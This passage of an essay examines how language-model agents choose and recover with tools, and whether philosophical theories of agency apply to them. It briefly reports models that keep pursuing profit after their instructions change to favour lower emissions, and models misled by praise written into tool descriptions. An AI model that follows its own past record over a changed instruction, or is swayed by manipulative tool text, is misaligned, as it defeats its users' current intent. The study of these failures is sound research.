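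In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers rewrote the system prompt to require lower emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. The record of their own past actions evidently influenced the two models that didn't switch more than the new instruction did. This looks like habit, but the researchers didn't tell the models that the prompt had changed, and a model that noticed the conflict might have taken the record as evidence of what the user wanted.

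Agents also fail more often on long tasks when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of distinct items from software repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 completed many of the 50-item tasks but only three of nine tasks in each 100-item condition. Length alone might explain much of the drop. At a constant error rate, an agent with a 58% chance of completing 50 items without a fatal mistake has a 34% chance of completing 100 (0.58²).

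### Changing tools after an error

Breaking a tool directly tests whether an agent will look for another way to reach its goal. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built 400 tasks from 270 simulated tools and made one or more tools fail in each. Some faults disappeared on a second attempt and others were permanent. Some produced an error message, while others returned a plausible-looking but wrong result, such as a negative number of items in stock. The table shows how often nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, responded appropriately when told in the prompt that tools might fail.

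| | Fault disappears on retrying | Fault is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Error message | 81% | 38% |
| Wrong result, no message | 28% | 18% |

The models were good at retrying failed calls but much worse at finding another way to complete the task. A quarter of the tasks had no alternative tool, so the right response to a permanent fault in those tasks was to stop.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when nothing failed and 49% when a tool failed temporarily with an error message. The warning, which also outlined ways to recover, raised the second figure to 76%. The model could evidently recover from these faults but often didn't unless prompted, much like the models that could measure blocks accurately but stopped early. *ComplexMCP* (2026) describes a similar problem in models including GPT-5, which often gave up on a task after a recoverable fault.

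Agents have even more trouble with their own mistakes, because these produce no error message. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) restarted 619 failed runs by agents that operate a desktop computer through the screen and the command line. They restarted the runs up to 25 steps after the decisive mistake, without telling the new agent that anything was wrong. Six agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, noticed the mistake in at most 44% of cases. Given three attempts, they completed at most 25.5% of the tasks.

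These cases were deliberately drawn from failed runs, so they are harder than usual. Half of the mistakes that eventually surfaced took at least 17 steps to appear, and the agents could see only the last 20 screenshots. Even so, there is a large gap between solving tasks from a clean start and recovering from mistakes. The model Kimi-K3 solved 67% of a related set of tasks from a clean start but noticed at most 18.5% of the mistakes in its own failed runs.

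### Recovery as a learned pattern

An agent that changes tools after an error may not be pursuing a goal, because training data contain recoveries too. A model could learn to write a second call after an error message just as it learns to write a first call after a request. Developers encourage this deliberately. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026) describes training transcripts that keep a failed call in the context but train the model only on the steps after it, and *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) builds simulated errors into reinforcement learning. Some recovery comes from software outside the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that a plugin for Google's agent framework retries a failed tool up to three times and adds guidance on what went wrong.

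Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Bench2Robust*, measured how much training can increase this behaviour. Tool failures lowered success in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by up to 46.7 percentage points. They then trained Qwen3-4B, with reasoning enabled, by reinforcement learning on shop customer-service tasks in which it had to retry, switch tools or give up. On new tasks of the same kind with failing tools, its success rose from 20.1% to 26.4%. The gain was only 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of function calling. If the model had learned a general way of weighing its remaining options, more of the gain should have carried over, though the gain was small even on the shop tasks.

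However, recoveries are more common in some training data than in others. Hu and colleagues compared seven earlier public datasets for computer-use agents and found explicit corrections in only one, where each correction came immediately after an error that the dataset's creators had inserted. Commercial developers may well have data with more corrections. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on 8,577 verified recoveries, the share of mistakes it detected rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Its success rate on ordinary tasks from a clean start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5% on one set, so the training taught it more than what to write after a mistake.

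Whether a model's response fits the fault matters more than where the model learned to recover. A habit of retrying after any error would work well on temporary faults and badly on permanent ones, which is roughly the pattern Zhu and colleagues found. But permanent faults would also be harder for an agent that evaluates its options, because it has to discover that retrying is useless and then find a substitute.

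In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), neither retrying nor switching was a good policy in itself, and agents succeeded when their response matched the particular fault. A brief explanation of what was wrong turned most failures into successes. An agent that retried out of habit would not have benefited from the explanation, so these agents could often choose a suitable response once they knew the problem, and their main weakness was in diagnosing it.

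An experimenter could test this further by having a tool return the same error code with either of two explanations, both in unfamiliar wording. One might mean that the service will be back in a minute, and the other that it has closed for good. A habit triggered by the code would produce the same next call in both cases.

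## What the evidence implies for attributing agency

Engineers use the word "agent" broadly. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues define agents as systems that act, observe the effects and use this feedback to adapt their behavior. An assistant that sends an email, gets an error and looks for another address meets this definition, regardless of how it picks its tools. Philosophers usually require more. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), van Lier and Muñoz-Gil point out that an electric door also interacts with its surroundings, but only a person seems to have a say in how they interact with theirs.

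Philosophers disagree about what separates the person from the door, and therefore about whether the experiments on tool selection are relevant to agency. To compare their views, suppose an assistant has two tools, `send_email` and `save_draft`. A user types "email Kevin that the delivery comes on Thursday", the model calls `send_email`, and the message reaches Kevin.

### A reason that causes the call

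The philosopher Donald Davidson explained actions by what he called primary reasons, in a 1963 paper that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A primary reason consists of a "pro attitude" towards actions of some kind, which can be anything from a lifelong value to a passing urge, and a belief that the action is of that kind. To have a primary reason for sending the email, the assistant would need something like a wish to get word to Kevin and a belief that calling `send_email` would do it.

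This pair also has to cause the action. Davidson notes that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. To adapt one of his examples, James may want to please his mother and know that going to church would please her, but go only because he likes the singing.

Probes have the same problem. A probe that finds information in a model's activations about whether a tool is needed shows, at most, that the model has a reason to call the tool, not that it calls the tool for that reason. On Davidson's view, an informative experiment would alter the model's internal representation of `send_email` so that the model represents it as only saving drafts. If the model then looked for another way to reach Kevin, its belief about the tool would be one of the causes of its calls.

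Behavioural tests can separate the belief and the goal that make up a reason for acting. Rewriting a tool's description should change the belief, and asking for a message to send next week should change the goal. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuned models often repeated an old action after the task had changed, so a wish to complete the new task can't have caused those actions. Qwen3-8B almost always opened a call when its prompt contained a call template but no tools. Without a tool description, it had no basis for a belief about what the call would do, so opening the call wasn't an action in Davidson's sense.

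A bad choice can still be an action. Davidson requires only that the agent saw something in favour of what it did. When GPT-4.1 used an "advanced" converter to turn five miles into kilometres, it may have acted for a poor reason. A mismatch between whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one doesn't rule out agency either. In a later essay on weakness of will, Davidson argues that the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent considers best. A model that registers no need for a search and searches anyway might be acting on some other reason, such as a preference for looking thorough. But this explanation requires independent evidence of that preference, because without it the same explanation would fit any call.

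Davidson also holds that we can attribute beliefs and desires only against a background of rationality, so one sensible tool call is not enough to attribute them to an agent. Its calls have to make sense together. Gemini 3.5 Flash seemed to favor whichever email tool had a description unlike the others, which doesn't fit with a wish to send email well.

If Davidson is right, knowing how language-model agents select tools would answer most of the question of whether they have agency. On his view, a tool call could count as an action if it depends on what the tool would do for the user's goal, but not if it depends only on familiar cues.

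### A state that gained control through learning

Fred Dretske also thought that action is behaviour under the control of thought, but his definition is easier for a machine to meet. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets it out as three conditions for an output to be an action:

- The system has an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in that state.
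- It learns this partly because the state correlates with the feature.

For example, a bird can learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when it sees them, and because eating them is rewarding, the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. The model's call to send an email could work the same way. If a certain state of the model correlates with requests to send a message, and training connects that state to `send_email` because of this correlation, then the call is an action.

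Under Dretske's definition, behavior produced by a learned association can therefore count as an action, so the definition doesn't separate evaluated choices from habits. It does exclude behavior produced by connections that weren't learned. When Gong and colleagues added a vector to Qwen3-8B, the model opened a tool call in response to "discuss". That call would not count as an action, because the researchers supplied the connection themselves.

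In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske distinguishes triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Similarly, a user's request triggers an agent's call to an email tool, and training explains why such a request leads to such a call. Experiments on trained models mostly identify triggering causes, so researchers have to vary the training to find structuring causes.

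Oddly, this makes the model's response to the tag `[WEB_INDEX_742]` some of the best evidence that tool calls can meet Dretske's conditions. Yang and colleagues' model searched in response to the tag only if the tag had accompanied factual questions in training, so that pairing is part of why it learned to search. It is less clear what the model's internal state represents. When a tagged maths problem triggers a pointless search, the state is accurate if it means "the tag is present" but wrong if it means "this is a factual question".

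Dretske did not expect his theory to apply to machines. Butlin cites a 1993 article in which Dretske argued that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible because intelligence must come from learning and nothing artificial does. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had already written about learning in neural networks. A reply from the same year, *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993), questions the learning requirement, suggesting that designers could preload a machine with states "destined" to acquire the right content. If so, even a connection engineers installed by hand might eventually support actions.

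### Learning from what a call brings about

Butlin objects that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures of pandas using internal patterns that correlate with pandas. It meets all three conditions but pursues no goal. Butlin argues that AlexNet lacks any sensitivity to instrumental value, meaning the value an output has because of what it makes possible later.

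On Butlin's definition, a system is an agent if it learned to produce its outputs through a process that takes in information about how outputs change later inputs and works towards better feedback over a whole episode. RL meets both conditions, but supervised learning meets neither because it compares each output with the correct one for that input. Butlin therefore denies that a supervised system trained to copy every move of an RL agent is itself an agent. Large language models that have only learned to predict text aren't agents either, since their predictions during training never affect what they see next.

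Tool calls illustrate this definition well, because the result of a call becomes part of the next input. A search earns no reward in itself but may make a correct answer possible two steps later. GRPO doesn't calculate what each call contributed, but that needn't disqualify it, because Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control, a simple method that averages the total reward that followed each action without recording what the action led to.

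On Butlin's definition, whether a tool call is an action depends on how the model learned to make it, regardless of how well the model chooses its tools. Lv and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example transcripts and another by RL. If both copies produced the same call to `send_email`, token for token, only the RL copy's call would be an action. The search that Yang and colleagues' model made in response to a tag would also come from the kind of learning the definition requires, although it was useless for the maths problem.

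Current training methods make Butlin's definition hard to apply. DeepSeek-V4 and Beam finished their training by imitating specialist models, at least some of which had learned through RL. If the finished model is only a mimic, it isn't an agent by this definition, however sensibly it handles the email. But each model wrote its own attempts during this stage, so its outputs affected its later inputs, and only the feedback came from teachers instead of from results. The definition gives no clear answer for such a model. It also implies that a developer could change whether a model counts as an agent by swapping the last two stages of training, even if the resulting models behaved identically.

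Anyone who finds that implausible may prefer a theory based on how the finished model works. Butlin replies that such theories do not easily distinguish AlexNet from a system that learned to play video games by RL. Neither does much reasoning before it produces an output, and they differ mainly in why they came to produce it. For the same reason, Butlin thinks an RL system remains an agent after its developers stop training it.

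How a model selects tools matters more for richer kinds of agency than for minimal agency. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that RL systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of their environment to look ahead may also act for reasons. The assistant would be looking ahead in this way if it called `send_email` because it predicted that a saved draft would leave Kevin uninformed. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats a similar ability, modeling what one's possible actions would lead to, as essential to any kind of agency. On this view, a system that could only match requests to tools would not be an agent. However, a system might be able to model outcomes but not do so for routine emails, so a habitual call wouldn't show that it lacks the ability.

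### Predicting calls from a goal

According to Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987), we can predict a system's behavior from its physics, from its design, or by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and will do what makes sense in light of them. Dennett calls the third approach the intentional stance. He argues that if it reliably predicts what a system does, the system has those beliefs and goals in the ordinary sense, whatever its history or inner workings.

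If the assistant's goal is to inform Kevin, we would expect it to send the email instead of saving a draft, try a messaging tool if email is down, and stop once Kevin has replied. Someone who thinks the assistant picks tools by matching words could also predict the call to `send_email`, because the user wrote "email", but not the other behaviour. If the assistant does all of this, Dennett would attribute the goal to it even if the mechanism turned out to be a vast set of associations. He would use a probe here only to help predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet.

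How models select tools still matters on Dennett's view, because different ways of selecting them lead to different behaviour in unusual situations. Attributing a goal to GPT-OSS-20B predicts its moves quite well in small grids, including mirrored ones. This approach works less well when tools are permanently broken, a situation in which Zhu and colleagues' models usually failed to respond appropriately. Predicting that the model will retry may be more accurate there. We might then attribute a more limited goal to the assistant, such as completing the usual steps for sending an email.

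### Agency by degrees

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, starts from a minimal notion of goals much like Dennett's but thinks agency involves more than that. Dung describes a system by its position on five dimensions, so one system can be more of an agent than another in some respects and less in others. The last column applies these dimensions to the email.

| Dimension | What counts towards it | The email to Kevin |
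|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | At a minimum, goals help to predict behaviour. At a high level, the system works out the value of outcomes instead of relying on stored values for actions | "Inform Kevin" predicts the call. A high level would take something like a devaluation test to establish |
| Autonomy | Starting to act without a prompt, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | The assistant has learned a lot but waits for a request |
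| Efficacy | Changing the world without a person in between | The call sends a real message, unless a person has to approve it |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value, over longer and longer periods | The assistant might look up Kevin's address first |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on reasons and endorse or reject them | Written reasoning would have to be able to overturn a call |

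Access to tools is enough to increase a language model's efficacy, meaning its ability to affect the world without help. A model that only writes text needs a person to act on its output, while one with an email tool can contact someone directly, whether or not it evaluated the tool. But efficacy isn't enough for agency. Dung describes a robot that picks its movements at random. It could affect the world without help, but it isn't an agent because it has no goals.

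The evidence on tool selection mainly concerns intentionality and the more demanding end of goal-directedness. Dung cites outcome-devaluation experiments as a way to identify goal-directed control in animals, but nobody seems to have run a full version of that test on tool calls. The evidence on intentionality is mixed. When Qwen3-4B was steered towards calling a tool, it wrote a good objection to using a volume control to play a song, then dismissed it. Reasoning helped Han and colleagues' language model for Korean business a great deal when it had to follow an unfamiliar policy, so its reasons could affect what it did, although applying a policy doesn't require reflecting on whether to accept it.

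Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil instead defend a threshold for agency. They think agents differ categorically from systems that have only some agent-like qualities, because we treat the two differently. We rely on machines but don't trust them as we trust people, so a system that is only agent-like should still have fail-safes. In their model, an agent's actions and goals always depend on its environment, its repertoire of possible behaviour, and what it has learned and achieved as an individual. They concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, but that combining them with a memory architecture and tool modules might produce an agent.

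They care most about whether the assistant's own past affects the email. If Kevin has ignored its last five emails, an agent might call or text him instead. A model that starts fresh with every conversation would send a sixth email, even if it compared the tools perfectly using the information in its prompt. By this standard, giving an assistant lasting memory could increase its agency more than improving its choice of tools.

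### When nothing is at stake for the system

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, deny that language models are autonomous agents, and better tool selection would not change their conclusion. They favour theories that ground the mind in a living body and its activity, and reject the view that having a mind means processing information about the world. They acknowledge that language models can easily count as agents on that view.

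Barandiaran and Almendros take three conditions for agency from these theories. An agent has to produce or sustain itself as an individual, its norms have to arise from what it needs to keep going, and it has to be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. Their model case is a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Its metabolism continually rebuilds it, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it, and it adjusts its movements accordingly. Agents can also be more complex and live by more than biological values. People also sustain an identity made up of habits and commitments, and the example given is a philosopher struggling to write a good paper.

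The model has nothing comparable at stake in the email to Kevin. If the message never arrives, the user may miss a delivery, but the model is no worse off. Its standard of success came from a loss function or reward that developers chose and from the user's request. An assistant that passed every counterfactual test would therefore still fail the conditions on individuality and norms. Barandiaran and Almendros would say that the assistant performs an operation, which people interpret in terms of a goal, while a person who sends the same email performs an action. They use "task" for what the operation and the action have in common.

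They think tools make some difference to only one condition, that the agent be the source of the interaction. A language model responds to a prompt, and they compare its output to something rolling down a fixed, though probabilistic, path. With memory, tools and its own earlier text to work from, a model can partly reshape that path. The experiments on long sequences of calls are relevant because they measure how far an agent's own actions determine what it does next.

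Barandiaran and Almendros also make the testable claim that language models never realise their own mistakes unless prompted, and take this as a sign that the models have no norms of their own. The claim is too strong for current systems, since Hu and colleagues' agents noticed some of the mistakes in failed runs without any hint of a problem. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept this result and keep their main conclusion, because a system can detect an error without the error mattering to it.

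Critics can object that Barandiaran and Almendros define agency so that only living or lifelike things qualify. Butlin sets aside such approaches as too focused on biology for the question about machine learning, and Dung thinks a definition should not rule out artificial agents in advance. But Barandiaran and Almendros don't require metabolism, so a machine that had to maintain itself through its actions, and whose goals came from that need, might qualify. Experiments on tool selection could help make that case only once such a machine existed.

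### Model, system or role

So far, "the assistant" has meant whatever sends the email, which could be the model, the model plus the software around it, or a character the model plays. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard to say what the system is. They consider the input as it passes through the network, the network's fixed operations, and hardware that works the same way whatever it is computing. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a frame of reference. That frame includes where we draw the system's boundary.

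Qwen3-8B's tendency to open a tool call depended on the call template in its scaffold. It would therefore be misleading to say that the model alone is inclined to use tools, because the inclination belongs to the model and template together.

The software around a model can also add behaviour that the model doesn't produce. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agentic language model as a model plus a harness, the code that builds its prompts, runs its tools and keeps the loop going. If the first attempt to email Kevin fails and a plugin automatically tries again, the system has persisted but the model has done nothing more. AutoTool is a more extreme case. The calls it made itself are attributable to the system, because the language model didn't choose them.

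It is more natural to attribute lasting goals to the system than to the model alone. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a language model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and uses notes and photographs to regain some control of his life. The model likewise keeps the goal of informing Kevin only by rereading the request in the conversation before each call. If the software deleted the request halfway through, the model would have no other record of it.

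*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests a third possibility, which is to think of a conversational system as playing a character. We can then apply words such as "believes" and "wants" to the character without assuming that they apply literally to the model. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a model says that it has thought of an object and answers questions about it, but if you rerun the last turn, it may name a different object that fits the same answers. The model never settled on an object, although the character it was playing claimed to have.

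Rerunning the email request could show in the same way whether the model had settled on sending the email. It probably had in many cases, since Esakkiraja and colleagues' early probes usually predicted whether small models would call a tool. Those choices were less open than the choice of object in the game.

Two other results fit the idea that the model is playing a role. Adding role instructions to the bare call template made Qwen3-8B open calls less readily. In Menon and colleagues' trading simulation, some models that took over from an agent with the wrong goal continued to pursue it, as if they had inferred their role from the record. Others returned to the original instructions, so a model doesn't always adopt the role that the recent text suggests.

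A model's tool calls have real effects even if the assistant is a role the model plays. Unlike an actor who plays a thief on stage and steals nothing, a model that plays an assistant with an email tool actually sends the email. Shanahan and colleagues make a similar point about role-playing systems that can act on the world.

Theories of agency differ on what counts as the agent. For Dretske and Butlin, it is whatever did the learning, which is the trained model, and Butlin specifies that the claims concern particular implementations, not algorithms in the abstract. Davidson requires both a belief and a desire, so the agent would have to be the model together with its prompt, since the goal of informing Kevin comes from the prompt. Dennett would choose whatever gives the best predictions when treated as an agent, which may be the system for some behaviour and the character for the rest. Experiments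 that change the scaffold while keeping the model fixed, or the reverse, can show how much each contributes to a choice, but not which of them is the agent.

### Consciousness and moral status

None of these results shows whether a system has experiences. Dung defines agency without reference to consciousness, partly because consciousness is hard to investigate. The definitions therefore allow a system to score highly on all five dimensions without feeling anything. Dung leaves open whether such a system is possible in practice.

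Moral status, meaning having interests that others should take into account, depends on further premises. Butlin's talk on AI welfare, *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, describes sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, as arguably sufficient for moral status and possibly necessary. If sentience is necessary, an assistant that chose its tools perfectly but felt nothing would have no interests to protect. A system that picked tools badly could still have such interests if sentience is sufficient, just as a newborn baby does.

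Dung considers it possible that agency contributes to moral status in its own right. If it does, experiments on tool selection would be indirectly relevant to moral status, because they help establish what kind of agency a system has. Connecting that agency to moral status would still require a moral argument.

### Who answers for a wrong call

Agency also doesn't imply moral responsibility. A cat that pushes a mug off a table is an agent on most of these theories, but nobody holds it morally responsible. Moral responsibility usually requires the ability to understand and act on moral reasons. Dung treats this ability as a special form of agency, not a requirement for agency in general. Evidence that a model compares its tools before calling one would therefore not be enough to show that it is blameworthy.

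People can be answerable for a tool call whether or not the assistant that made it has intentions. Suppose an assistant finds two Kevins in the address book and sends a customer's bank details to the wrong one. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to turn on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler. His one action was intentional as turning on the light but not as alerting the prowler. The assistant's call might likewise be intentional as an email to Kevin but not as a disclosure of bank details. A human clerk could make the same mistake, and the company would still have to deal with the consequences. So knowing that the assistant was an agent with intentions wouldn't settle who should compensate the customer.

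The developer trained the model and decided which errors to test for. The company that deployed it connected it to an address book and an email program, and decided whether a person had to approve messages. Both can be criticized for these decisions whether the model evaluated its options or matched a pattern. Similarly, the law often holds employers responsible for what their employees do at work, and owners responsible for what their dogs or machines do, although employees, dogs and machines differ greatly in agency.

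Courts and legislators have begun to apply the same reasoning to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. A British Columbia tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to pay damages. California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect in January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still dispute whether the system caused the harm, or whether anyone could have foreseen it.

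Research on tool selection affects what people should foresee. Given Wang's results, for example, they should expect praise in a tool's description to sometimes lead a model to choose an inadequate tool. A company that lets outside suppliers write their own tool descriptions therefore has reason to check the descriptions, and to require approval before an assistant sends anything it can't take back.
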